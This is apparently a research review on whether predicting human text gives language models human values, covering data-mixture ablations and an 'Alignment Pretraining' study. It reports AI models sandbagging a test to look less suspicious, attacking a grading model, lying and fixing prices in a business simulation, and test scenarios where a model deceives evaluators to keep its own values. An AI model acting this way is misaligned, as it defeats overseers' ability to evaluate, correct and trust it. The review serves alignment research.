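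## Arguments about whether predicting human text gives a model human values

People who think pretraining gives a model human values disagree about how it does so, and their explanations require different amounts of text about people. Some require it to make up a large part of the corpus, others require only enough for a model to form a concept, and for a few the share doesn't matter. The counterarguments vary in the same way, so an experiment that halved the text about people would seriously test some of these views but provide little evidence about others.

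### Learning a concept of human values

John Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, asked whether AI systems might end up with human values if developers simply kept scaling up deep learning. His argument that they might has four steps:

1. A network that can't keep track of everything predicts best by using concepts that summarise what matters at a distance.
2. What people value is part of any good summary of people.
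3. A network trained only to predict will therefore probably contain a simple internal representation of human values. Wentworth gave this a 70% chance.
4. If developers then train the network on feedback about what people want, it can score well by acting on that representation. Given step 3, he put the chance of success at 10 to 20%.

Multiplying the two gives 7 to 14%. Wentworth's overall estimate was about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long run, when AI systems would have to align their own successors.

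The first step depends on the network's limited capacity. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest perfectly without containing anything that stands for "tree". A real network has to discard most of that detail, and it can still predict what an observer across the field would see, because the position of a molecule in the bark makes no difference at that distance. The information that still matters from there is roughly what people mean by "tree". Wentworth calls this kind of concept a natural abstraction, and he points out that networks trained only to predict often represent trees simply, sometimes with a single neuron.

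The second step is weaker. Values are a property of people, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees, and the largest part of Wentworth's doubt was about how such properties fit the theory. People also disagree about values, so a network could predict a libertarian and a Jesuit by learning what each wants, without learning a single representation of what humans want. Researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to human moral perceptions, but that finding is compatible with models learning either separate representations or a single one.

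The fourth step has to work with imperfect feedback, since raters can reward an answer that only looks good. Wentworth hoped the feedback might be too noisy for the network to learn the raters' habits, so that it would do better by using the concept of values it already had. But the feedback would also have to be accurate enough to pick out that concept, and he conceded that no feedback may meet both conditions. He thought the most likely failure was that developers would unwittingly select a system for seeming to do what they wanted.

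Wentworth's argument requires enough text about people for a model to form the concept of human values, but it gives no reason to think that doubling the share of such text after that would help. A larger share might even do harm, since a model that understands people better should also be better at guessing what a hurried rater will approve.

### Norms that come with the language

The Cosmos Institute's essay argues that developers should expect partial alignment by default, because using language involves following rules. For example, a promise binds the person who makes it, and an accusation calls for a reply. A model can't predict conversations well without learning such rules, and the essay suggests that there is no sharp line between them and full moral standards, such as what counts as fair. If so, a model that has mastered language has also absorbed much of human morality, and post-training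 only has to make some of it more prominent.

There is some evidence that linguistic and social skills go together. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested 48 open models on reading mental states and on pragmatics (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words). The two scores correlated at 0.68. In an analysis that accounted for each model's size and whether it was fine-tuned, mental-state scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language ability did.

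However, these are measures of ability. A con artist understands what a promise leads people to expect and uses that understanding to cheat them. The essay suggests that a system whose competence consists in using norms may be unable to be indifferent to them, but it doesn't explain why such a system couldn't be like the con artist.

The essay also argues that models go wrong in familiar human ways. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for example, apparently underperformed on one test to look less suspicious, and it tried to attack a grading model that had rejected its work. The essay compares this to how people behave under pressure. But a system with thoroughly alien goals would have just as much reason to hide its abilities from its examiners, so the first example is consistent with both human-like and alien goals.

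The essay names two findings that would refute its view. The first is that a prompt's framing has no effect on how humanlike a base model's behaviour is. That test is too easy to pass, since even GPT-3 adjusted Pat's beliefs about falling objects to fit what Pat had seen. The second is that developers could align a system trained without human language, demonstrations or ratings as easily as they align a language model. That test compares human text with none. The essay accepts that the prior depends on what is in the corpus, but neither finding would show whether Beam has a weaker prior than Olmo 3, whose narrow human share is about twice as large.

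### Human authorship of technical text

One could also argue that the subject of the text doesn't matter, because people wrote nearly all of the corpus for a purpose and with readers in mind. On this view, a model must learn something about human purposes to predict a physics paper or a program well, so a count that leaves out technical text understates how much of the corpus reflects human purposes.

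Synthetic text weakens the premise that people wrote the training data. Text that a person did write may reveal only narrow purposes, such as being correct and clear. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it. The process that produces a table of boiling points is mostly chemistry.

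Text written by humans can still be an unrepresentative sample of human life. Schneier on Security's *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* points out that people are crueller online than face to face. Someone may rage at a neighbour in a forum and make up with them the next day in an unrecorded conversation, so a model trained on the forum learns only from the angry posts.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

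The blogger Dynomight distinguishes making an AI know what people want from making it want to do those things, and doubts that solving the first problem makes the second any easier. Wentworth's argument depends on the opposite view, that human values are easier to train into a network that already represents them simply.

Predicting human text doesn't seem, by itself, to give a model the values that the text expresses. *Nature less than nurture for AIs* gives the example of a system trained only to predict, which would say "I'm hungry" when it expected those words to come next, whether or not it was hungry. It would likewise say "I would never lie to you" whether or not that was true.

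Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that distinguishes a model's knowledge from its preferences. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant that the model would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant that it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, the post-trained model consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%. Pretraining had surely taught the base model that people condemn mass poisoning, but this knowledge didn't bias its prediction of a fair coin, and the bias appeared only after post-training.

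The evidence for a connection is better once post-training has begun. Marks and colleagues cite work showing that some internal features respond strongly to pretraining text in which people are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When researchers activate one of these features in a finished model, the assistant displays that trait. The model apparently uses the same features to recognise a trait in others and to exhibit it, which would make it easier for post-training to turn knowledge of both virtues and vices into behaviour.

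Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that partial success in giving an AI human values would not be enough. On the book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* distinguishes an AI that has all human values but gives them little weight from an AI that has only some of them. The first might set aside a small part of its resources for human flourishing, while the second might most prefer a world that satisfies the human values it has but contains no people. Their argument is about superintelligent systems with far more options than today's models, so the good behaviour of current assistants is weak evidence against it. The argument also implies that training a system on a corpus that is one-quarter about people would not make its values one-quarter favourable to humanity.

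### Predicting many authors without becoming one

In his essay on prediction, Yudkowsky disputes the idea that a network trained on human writing will think like a human. To predict text, a system has to infer what produced it, including each writer's mistakes. This is different from being one of the writers, and harder, so he argues that it would be surprising if the system did it by thinking as they do.

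He illustrates the difficulty with a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a system predicting it has to factor each product. He also compares the model to an actress playing an error-prone character. She has to know which errors the character would make but needn't be prone to them herself.

The factoring example shows that the training objective can reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the text. It is weaker evidence about how a network predicts ordinary writing. Human thinking produced that writing, so imitating human thinking may be an efficient way to predict it. One reader objects in a reply that a system trained by prediction isn't necessarily a predictor in every respect, and that how it thinks depends on whether its task is different, not on whether it is harder.

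If a language model is like an actress playing the assistant, it might have aims of its own that show when it is out of the role. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting. The model treated the request as text inside a programming file and completed the file. Marks and colleagues take such results as evidence against a strong hidden agent behind the assistant, though they count the coin experiment as an exception.

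If Yudkowsky is right, more text about people would improve the performance without making the performer any more human.

### Models as stores of culture

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models summarise what people have written and let others use it, so they belong with print, libraries and markets. They reject the view of a model as a performer, and they distinguish models from agents, which perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and form new goals. In this view, a model passes on human values without having any. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter, for example, is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

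Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, puts the technical case more bluntly. Pretraining fits a model to reproduce the distribution of text in its corpus, and a prompt selects part of that distribution. Suppose that in a fraction $p$ of stories about a lost wallet, the finder returns it. If a model gives that ending probability $q$, its average loss on the ending is

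$$-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. An ideal model would therefore return the wallet exactly as often as the people in its corpus do.

But $p$ is a fraction of the stories about wallets, not of the whole corpus, so adding a trillion tokens of Python wouldn't change it. Even if a model perfectly mirrors its text, its defaults depend on the balance of text about each situation. The overall human share could fall by half without affecting those defaults.

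Real models fall short of this ideal, so the overall share of data about humans matters somewhat. Farrell and colleagues note that models tend to be most accurate about situations common in their data and least accurate about rare or new ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* adds that this is likely to disadvantage small groups and people who appear less often in the corpus. Models' predictions also draw on similar contexts, as Shalizi explains, so stories about lost phones would affect what a model predicts about the wallet.

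The claim that models have no goals is harder to defend for finished assistants than for base models. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise a business's profits, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. Calling the model a text predictor doesn't show that it had no goal. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that this description confuses levels, because a person predicts the next sensation on the same level that a model predicts the next token.

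### Choosing among characters

Marks and colleagues argue that an assistant's goals belong to the character the model is simulating. When developers train a model on a reply, the effect depends on what sort of character would have written that reply. Training a model to insert security flaws into code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The same training doesn't have this broad effect if the training prompts ask for insecure code, since complying with the request doesn't suggest malice.

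In the strictest version of this idea, post-training works like Bayesian updating:

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{replies}) \propto P(\text{replies} \mid \text{character}) \times P(\text{character}).$$

The last term is the character's prior probability, which comes from pretraining. Suppose a kind character starts out a million times less probable than a rude one, but each training example is twice as likely to come from the kind one. Twenty independent examples would make the two about equally probable, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. Doubling the kind character's prior would reduce the number needed by just one, but if its prior were zero, its probability would stay zero no matter how many examples there were.

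Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, and real networks don't update so neatly. But it shows how a character could matter greatly to a finished model even if the corpus contained little about that character. Marks and colleagues worry about traits that rarely appear in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off, and suggest writing new stories that include them.

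One of their examples shows how much a model's output depends on context. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories of AI takeover. Such stories are a large part of what people have written about AIs with secret goals, though they must be a tiny part of any corpus.

### Whether reinforcement learning overrides the corpus

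Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, whether or not a human would do it. With enough of it, a model might lose any tendencies inherited from human text that don't help it get reward, and the makeup of the corpus would then have little effect on its values. AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can pursue a goal skilfully without any human examples. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts that the system learned Go entirely by playing against itself and surpassed the best human players within three days.

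But AlphaGo Zero had no pretrained characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues expect a language model to adapt the characters it has, because that is simpler than developing a new kind of agency. The evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

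The amount of computing used in pretraining and reinforcement learning is a poor guide to which matters more, because pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning often gives it a single score for a long answer. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account became no less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this. They expect further growth to make other kinds of agency more likely. For instance, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention, even if none of the characters had that aim. A commenter on their post suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning could instead distort the existing character, as it does in the scenario *AI 2027*.

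### What would count against each view

| View | Role of the human share | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction creates a concept of human values | Only needs to be large enough for the concept to form | Models predict people well but have no simple representation of what people value |
| Norms come with language | The makeup of the corpus matters, but no one has specified a share | Models that saw little human language are just as easy to align |
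| Human authorship is enough | Subject is irrelevant, but the synthetic share matters | Replacing human-written manuals with human-written text about people greatly changes a model's values |
| Knowing values isn't holding them | More text adds knowledge, not commitment | More text about people reliably changes what models choose, even after identical post-training |
| Predictors needn't think like authors | Affects the performance, not the performer | Models keep reasoning like people in situations unlike any in their text |
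| Models are stores of culture | The balance within each situation sets the defaults | Defaults stay the same when that balance changes |
| Assistants are characters from the corpus | Each character only has to appear often enough to be learned | Assistants behave in ways that fit no character in the corpus |
| Reinforcement learning overrides the corpus | Matters less as reinforcement learning grows | Models trained on different corpora keep different values after the same heavy reinforcement learning |

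Testing these predictions requires separating the share of text about people from the amount. Replacing half of that text with code reduces both. Keeping all of it and adding code reduces only the share, though it also lengthens training. If adding code didn't change how much a model learned about people, but replacing text with code reduced it, the amount would matter rather than the share, which would be a poor measure of the amount.

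## Experiments that change the mixture and measure social knowledge

If a model needs a large share of text about people to understand people, cutting that share should lower its scores on social questions. A mixture ablation can test this by training otherwise identical models on different data mixtures and comparing them. Researchers usually run these experiments to improve scores on science, coding or general knowledge, but some have also included a social test.

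### Cutting text about family and friends

Wettig and colleagues used their topic labels to train a series of models on different selections of web pages. Each model had about 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on about 29 billion tokens, all from the same crawl. The architecture and training settings stayed the same, so the models differed mainly in their training data. The team gave each model nine tests, with five solved examples before each question.

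One of the nine was Social IQa, a multiple-choice test of common sense about people's motives, feelings and reactions. A question might describe someone who spills coffee on a colleague's notes and ask what that person will want to do next. Each question has three options, so a model guessing at random will get about 33% right.

The table shows six of the runs. Wettig and colleagues chose three of the mixtures to raise scores on MMLU (academic exam questions), HellaSwag (predicting how everyday situations continue), or both. Two others came from quality filters. The narrow shares are sums of the published topic figures.

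| Training text | Social Life (%) | Narrow share (%) | Social IQa (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted crawl | 4.8 | 25.5 | 49.9 |
| Topics chosen for MMLU | 0.1 | 20.6 | 48.8 |
| Topics chosen for HellaSwag | 6.1 | 20.3 | 47.6 |
| Topics chosen for both | 5.1 | 22.5 | 47.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 1.3 | 26.0 | 47.9 |
| DCLM-fasttext filter | 4.4 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

The MMLU mixture contained almost no pages about family, friends and relationships, yet its Social IQa score was only 1.1 points below the unadjusted crawl's. The HellaSwag mixture had the most text on social life and the lowest score. Across the six runs, the correlation between the Social Life share and the Social IQa score was essentially zero (0.03).

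This doesn't mean that a model can learn about people without reading about them. Even 0.1% of 29 billion tokens is about 29 million, roughly the length of 250 novels. The topic label also covers only the main subject of a page. The MMLU mixture had more politics than the crawl and nearly twice as much crime and law, and a model could learn from a court report that people resent being cheated. The remaining text may have been enough, as it may have been for the facts that survived when Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences supporting them.

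The narrow share has a higher correlation with the score, 0.77, but this falls to 0.37 without the DCLM-fasttext run, which has both the highest narrow share and the highest score. That run is also a poor test of the effect of subject matter, because most of the filter's benefit on other tests came from which pages it picked within each category. The unadjusted crawl and the FineWeb-Edu text have almost the same narrow share, but their scores differ by two points.

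Even with all six runs, the 95% interval for the correlation extends from about −0.1 to 0.97. Wettig and colleagues also trained three models on mixtures that reweighted topics and formats together. These mixtures have about the same topic shares as the three topic mixtures, and adding their runs lowers the correlation to 0.50.

The best-fitting line through the six runs rises by 0.2 points on Social IQa for each percentage point of narrow share. If the relation is real, going from Olmo 3's estimated narrow share of 19% to Beam's 9% would lower the score by about two points, assuming the line holds that far below the range of the data.

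### How much of the difference is noise

A test score is an estimate based on a limited number of questions. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

*The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of training mixtures, lists 1,954 questions for Social IQa. With that many questions and accuracy close to one half, the standard error is 1.1 points, as large as the drop Wettig and colleagues found after removing nearly all the text on social life. The standard error would be larger if they used only some of the questions.

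Comparing two models is more precise than this suggests, because they answer the same questions and some of the chance variation cancels out. The standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the fraction of questions that exactly one of the models gets right. Wettig and colleagues don't give $d$, but if it is 0.3, the standard error is 1.2 points. The drop of 1.1 points, or about 21 questions, is less than one standard error.

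Even if all six models were equally good, chance would put the best about 2.2 points ahead of the worst on average, under the same assumption about $d$. The actual gap is 3.1 points, so the table may contain a real difference, but it can't be confidently attributed to a particular mixture. A test would need about 23,500 questions, twelve times as many as Social IQa has, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point.

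Training also adds noise, because two models trained on the same mixture with different random seeds will score differently. Wettig and colleagues report a single run for each mixture. They dropped BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because they considered its results unreliable. The model trained on the unadjusted crawl scored 63.8% on it, higher than the DCLM-fasttext model's 54.4%.

Scores on some of the other tests changed much more clearly with the mixture. Raising science from 4.1% to 26.3% of the text, as the MMLU mixture did, raised the score on easy school science questions from 62.2% to 70.2%. Across all 17 runs that Wettig and colleagues report, scores on that test ranged over 11 points, while Social IQa scores ranged over 3.3 points, all between 47% and 51%. The experiments could therefore detect the effect of a large change in science text on science questions. They found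 no similar effect for text on social life, either because what Social IQa tests is spread throughout the web or because the test is not sensitive enough for models this small.

The HellaSwag results are some reason to count everyday text as relevant. The model trained on the mixture chosen for HellaSwag scored 60.1% on it, and the one trained on the MMLU mixture scored 52.7%. With about 10,000 questions, that gap is far outside the sampling error. The HellaSwag mixture had 16.5% Home & Hobbies and 12.3% Sports & Fitness, while the MMLU mixture had 1.1% and 0.1%. Only the broad human share includes these topics. Still, many HellaSwag questions depend on how objects and bodies move, and a model can answer a question about waxing a ski with little information about the person doing it.

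### Personal writing may matter more than subject

Changing the formats of the pages affected Social IQa scores as much as changing the topics did. A model trained on the HellaSwag topic mixture scored 47.6% when Wettig and colleagues didn't reweight the formats and 50.3% when they did. The topic shares were nearly the same in both runs, so a difference in topic can't explain the 2.7-point gain.

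The published format figures allow a comparison like the one for the narrow share, but using the share of text in the seven personal formats, such as blogs, comment sections and creative writing.

| Training text | Seven personal formats (%) | Social IQa (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted crawl | 39.4 | 49.9 |
| Formats chosen for MMLU | 38.7 | 50.6 |
| Formats chosen for HellaSwag | 40.6 | 48.7 |
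| Formats chosen for both | 29.6 | 47.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 25.2 | 47.9 |
| DCLM-fasttext filter | 53.1 | 50.7 |

The correlation between personal writing and score is 0.81, or 0.75 without the DCLM-fasttext run. The two selections with the least personal writing score lowest. This would make sense if models learned about motives and reactions mainly from people describing their own lives and answering one another, whatever the topic. But six runs are very few, the scores are as noisy as before, and the correlation's 95% interval just includes zero. The result is a reason to test personal writing in an experiment, and to be careful about using subject as the only measure of human content.

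### Replacing web text with code

None of those mixtures took the narrow share of web text below 20%, but mixing in code can lower it much further. Fan and colleagues trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on each of nine mixtures, which combined three sources of web text (RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM) with code and curated text in three proportions.

| Mixture | Web (%) | Code (%) | Curated text (%) |
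|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 65 | 25 | 10 |
| Balanced | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Code-heavy | 25 | 45 | 30 |

If a quarter of the web text is on the narrow topics, the web's contribution to the narrow share falls from about 17% in the first mixture to about 6% in the last. The total narrow share falls less because the curated text includes books.

For the billion-parameter models, Fan and colleagues report that the share of code correlated at −0.94 with scores on HellaSwag and −0.77 with scores on PIQA, a test of physical intuition about everyday objects. The correlation with Social IQa was +0.51. (One chart's caption gives −0.80 for HellaSwag at this size, and −0.94 for the smaller models.) They suggest that code hurts physical reasoning because it contains few descriptions of the physical world, but that it may help with more abstract reasoning, including reasoning about social situations.

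The negative results are fairly secure, but the positive one isn't. With nine mixtures, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. Fan and colleagues examined 20 tests, and even if code had no effect on any of them, we would expect about three to show a correlation this strong, positive or negative. The nine mixtures contain only three levels of code, and the three web sources at each level add their own variation.

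A more basic problem is that code's share never changed alone. Whenever it rose by ten points, curated text also rose by ten points and web text fell by twenty, so no analysis of these nine mixtures can separate their effects. Social IQa scores might have risen because the models were trained on more books and question-and-answer threads. HellaSwag scores might have fallen because the models were trained on fewer web pages about everyday activities, rather than because of the added code.

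Fan and colleagues call Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and BoolQ social reasoning tests, which makes the pattern look broader than it is. The correlations with code were +0.24 for CommonsenseQA and +0.35 for BoolQ. By the tests' own descriptions, CommonsenseQA tests general commonsense and BoolQ tests knowledge of the world, so only Social IQa is specifically about people.

Still, the study gives no sign that a large cut in web text damages social knowledge. If Social IQa depended on the narrow share as strongly as HellaSwag seems to depend on ordinary web text, its correlation with code should have been clearly negative. But a correlation doesn't show how many points a score changed, so the result is compatible with either a small loss or a small gain.

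Fan and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same set of instructions with answers. Among the larger models, the mixtures that scored well on Social IQa before this step mostly scored well afterwards, with a correlation of 0.82. Among the smaller models, the correlation was only 0.30. So at the larger size, this simple kind of post-training didn't erase whatever differences the mixture made. The study did not include reinforcement learning.

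### Adding code without removing text

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tested code both as a replacement for text and as an addition to it. This design separates the effect of text's share of the data from the effect of its amount. They trained models with 374 million parameters on English web text and code from GitHub, using five random seeds for each mixture.

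One set of runs held the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced up to 90% of the text with code. The other set trained every model on the same 132 billion tokens of text and added code until it made up half of the total. Because the added code made training longer, the experiment also included models trained for the same length of time on text alone.

Code helped with arithmetic and with translating sentences into logical notation. When code replaced text, the gains in arithmetic peaked at 40 to 50% code and then shrank. In both sets of runs, scores on some tests of language and general knowledge fell as the share of code rose.

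The most social of these tests, Implicatures, measures whether a model can infer what a speaker means by an indirect answer. In one example, someone is asked "But aren't you afraid?" and replies that sharks never attack anybody. Recognizing that this means no takes some idea of why a person would mention sharks' habits in reply.

At face value, the results suggest that English's share of the training data matters as well as its amount, because adding code lowered the score even though the models read just as much English. Petty and colleagues suspect that seeing relatively less language weakens the assumptions about language that a model brings to new sentences. Another possibility is that code competes with English for a small network's limited capacity, in which case the effect should shrink as models grow. Petty and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Aryabumi and others that found similar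 losses in world knowledge in models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters, still far smaller than most models in use.

The evidence that code harms some tasks is also statistically weaker than the evidence that it helps others. Petty and colleagues found the harmed tasks by searching 204 tasks for downward trends, and such a search will turn up some by chance. To check the overall pattern, they shuffled the code shares within each task many times and compared the real trends with the shuffled ones. For multiple-choice tasks in the replacement runs, the real trends varied more than expected by chance ($p = 0.0002$), and their upper quarter was higher than expected by chance ($p = 0.006$). Neither the average nor the lower quarter differed significantly from chance.

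Petty and colleagues don't report a result for Social IQa, and Implicatures is only a partial substitute. Their design is still the right one for the question. Repeating it with larger models and a larger social test would show whether training on more technical text reduces a model's knowledge of people.

### When Olmo 2 learns to track beliefs

Social IQa combines many kinds of social knowledge in one score. False-belief tests are narrower and measure whether a model keeps track of what a character knows. Two 2026 studies followed this ability through the training of the Olmo 2 models. Neither changed the data mixture, but both show how large a model must be, and how much text it must be trained on, before it has an ability that the mixture could affect.

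Both studies used the same 192 stories about moved objects, which are variations on 12 plots. In one plot, Marta moves David's wine from the garage to the fridge, and David either sees her do it or doesn't. The last sentence says where he "thinks" the wine is or where he "goes to get" it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* gives each model's accuracy at the end of pretraining. The last column is the average of the two before it.

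| Olmo 2 size | Wording | Character missed the move (%) | Character saw the move (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | thinks | 29 | 75 | 52 |
| 1 billion | goes to get | 25 | 77 | 51 |
| 7 billion | thinks | 56 | 69 | 63 |
| 7 billion | goes to get | 4 | 100 | 52 |
| 13 billion | thinks | 94 | 19 | 56 |
| 13 billion | goes to get | 54 | 90 | 72 |
| 32 billion | thinks | 98 | 35 | 67 |
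| 32 billion | goes to get | 83 | 75 | 79 |

When the question says "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model nearly always names the original place, whether or not the character saw the move. A model that always did so would score 100% when the character missed the move and 0% when the character saw it, an average of 50%. The 13-billion-parameter model's average is barely higher, even though it scores higher than people, who get about 83% right, when the character missed the move. When the question says "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model tends to name the new place instead. Only the largest model, with the "goes to get" wording, answers at least three-quarters of the questions correctly in both cases.

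Rivière and colleagues likewise found that size and wording mattered. Among the models they tested, only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 models beat chance when the character had missed the move, and only when the question said "thinks". With the other wording, both did worse than chance. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that below-chance result conflicts with the 54% in the table. The two studies calculated the probability of a word slightly differently, which may explain the discrepancy because accuracy changes abruptly late in training. Each percentage in the table also rests on only 48 passages, so 54% is not reliably different from chance.

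The 7-billion-parameter model mastered basic grammar within 25 billion tokens but needed at least 300 billion before it stayed above chance on false beliefs. (*Traces of Social Competence* gives the grammar figure as 0.05% of training tokens, which seems to be a misprint for 0.5%, since it also puts the false-belief result at 12.5% and calls that 25 times later.) Wettig and colleagues trained their models on only 29 billion tokens. If those models learned at a similar rate, none of them would have begun to acquire the ability to handle false beliefs, so the choice of web pages could not have made much difference to it.

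Rivière and colleagues compared Olmo 2 with the Pythia models, which are similar in size but were trained on about a tenth as many tokens. Pythia models of every size performed at chance, and the smallest Olmo 2 model gained little from its much longer training. Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both size and a large amount of text. However, Pythia was also trained on a different corpus, the Pile, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text. Rivière and colleagues add that even the successful models needed orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime.

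### What the false-belief scores measure

Rivière and colleagues also asked the 13-billion-parameter model about the character who moves the object and therefore always knows where it is. When the question said that Marta "thinks" the wine is somewhere, the model favoured the place she had taken it from. It was more likely to make this mistake when David had missed the move, although his ignorance doesn't affect what Marta knows.

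The model learned to answer factual questions about where the object was at the beginning and end of a story, and who had moved it, before it did well on questions about false beliefs. One would expect this order if the model used those facts to work out beliefs. But when asked who had first put the object in its place, it kept naming the wrong character. It could correctly answer where David believed the wine was even though it couldn't identify David as the one who had put it there.

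An experiment in *Traces of Social Competence* confirms that the word "thinks" itself affects the answers. The researchers gave a post-trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 pairs of passages that differed only in wording and calculated the difference between the internal states they produced. They then added this difference to the model's internal state as it read other stories with "goes to get". The model became more accurate when the character had missed the move and less accurate when the character had seen it, which is the same effect as using the word "thinks".

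So a model can learn something true about how people talk from "thinks", a common word in text about people, and also misjudge what people know because of it. More text about people might strengthen the association between "thinks" and wrong beliefs without making the model better at following a story. In the table, the larger models do better when the character missed the move, but with "thinks" the two largest do worse when the character saw the move.

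The researchers checked that the test passages were not in Olmo 2's published training data. They could not rule out that the model had learned the general pattern, because psychologists have used stories about moved objects for decades and the classic version is well known. They propose pretraining models on a corpus without such stories. This mixture ablation would target social knowledge much more precisely than changing the share of a broad topic.

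### From knowledge to values, and from small models to large ones

These experiments measure how well a model predicts what people feel, mean or believe, which it can do without having good values. Even if cutting text about people had clearly lowered Social IQa scores, researchers would have needed a separate test to find out whether the models' choices had changed. Stable scores would not show that the models' values had stayed the same either, since text can change which behaviour a model treats as normal without changing how well it predicts people's reactions.

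The other limitation of these experiments is the small size of their models. Fan and colleagues found that in their smaller models, code had almost no relation (0.12) to scores on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but in their larger models the relation was strongly negative (−0.68). Choosing FineWeb-Edu over RefinedWeb raised the average score on tests of this kind by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters and lowered it by 4.4 at 1 billion. If an effect can change direction between two models this small, these experiments are a weak guide to what the same change would do to a model hundreds of times larger.

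A larger model might need a smaller share of text about people, because it can learn more from each page and has more capacity for other material. It might also benefit from differences in the text that a small model can't use. The false-belief results show that the second possibility is serious. A mixture that improved belief tracking could show no benefit in a model with one billion parameters and still help one with 32 billion.

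## Experiments that add or remove text about values

The experiments on social knowledge changed the balance of broad subjects in the pretraining data and tested what models know about people. Other researchers have altered a much smaller part of the text, often 1% or less, and tested what models choose to do. Their results show how much a small amount of text can change a model's choices, but they bear only indirectly on text about humans, because most of the altered text describes how AI systems behave.

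### Adding and removing text about AI

People have written a great deal about AI systems that lie to their makers or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether training on such text makes a model more likely to act that way, an effect the researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training.

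The team trained one model on the unaltered corpus. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove text that discussed AI or described sinister non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the mid-training data, and the team replaced the removed text by repeating some of the remaining documents. They trained the other two models on the unaltered corpus plus about 1% synthetic text. One received documents in which AIs misbehave, and the other received documents in which AIs could misbehave but choose not to. Both sets included imitation research papers, news reports, textbook chapters and science fiction.

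The removal was crude, because the list probably caught many pages that mention AI only in passing. It flagged 9.3% of the corpus, which came from DCLM, while all of Science & Technology makes up only 8.4% of the text that DCLM's filter selects.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values and deceive the evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions, basing 2,671 on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 on a textbook. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

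| Training text | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

A model that ignored the situation would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. The documents about misbehaving AIs didn't produce a model that prefers to misbehave. The six-point rise may be due to chance, because the team trained only one model per condition. The fall from 45% to 9% is much harder to attribute to chance.

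All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on unaltered text still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about misbehaving AIs now did better than the one trained on unaltered text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier for post-training to target.

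This is weaker evidence of persistence than it looks, because the safety examples in the post-training data mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or abusive material, while the test concerns AIs that deceive people or seek power. Post-training is unlikely to overwrite a behaviour it doesn't target. The study also left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning problems that leading developers now use.

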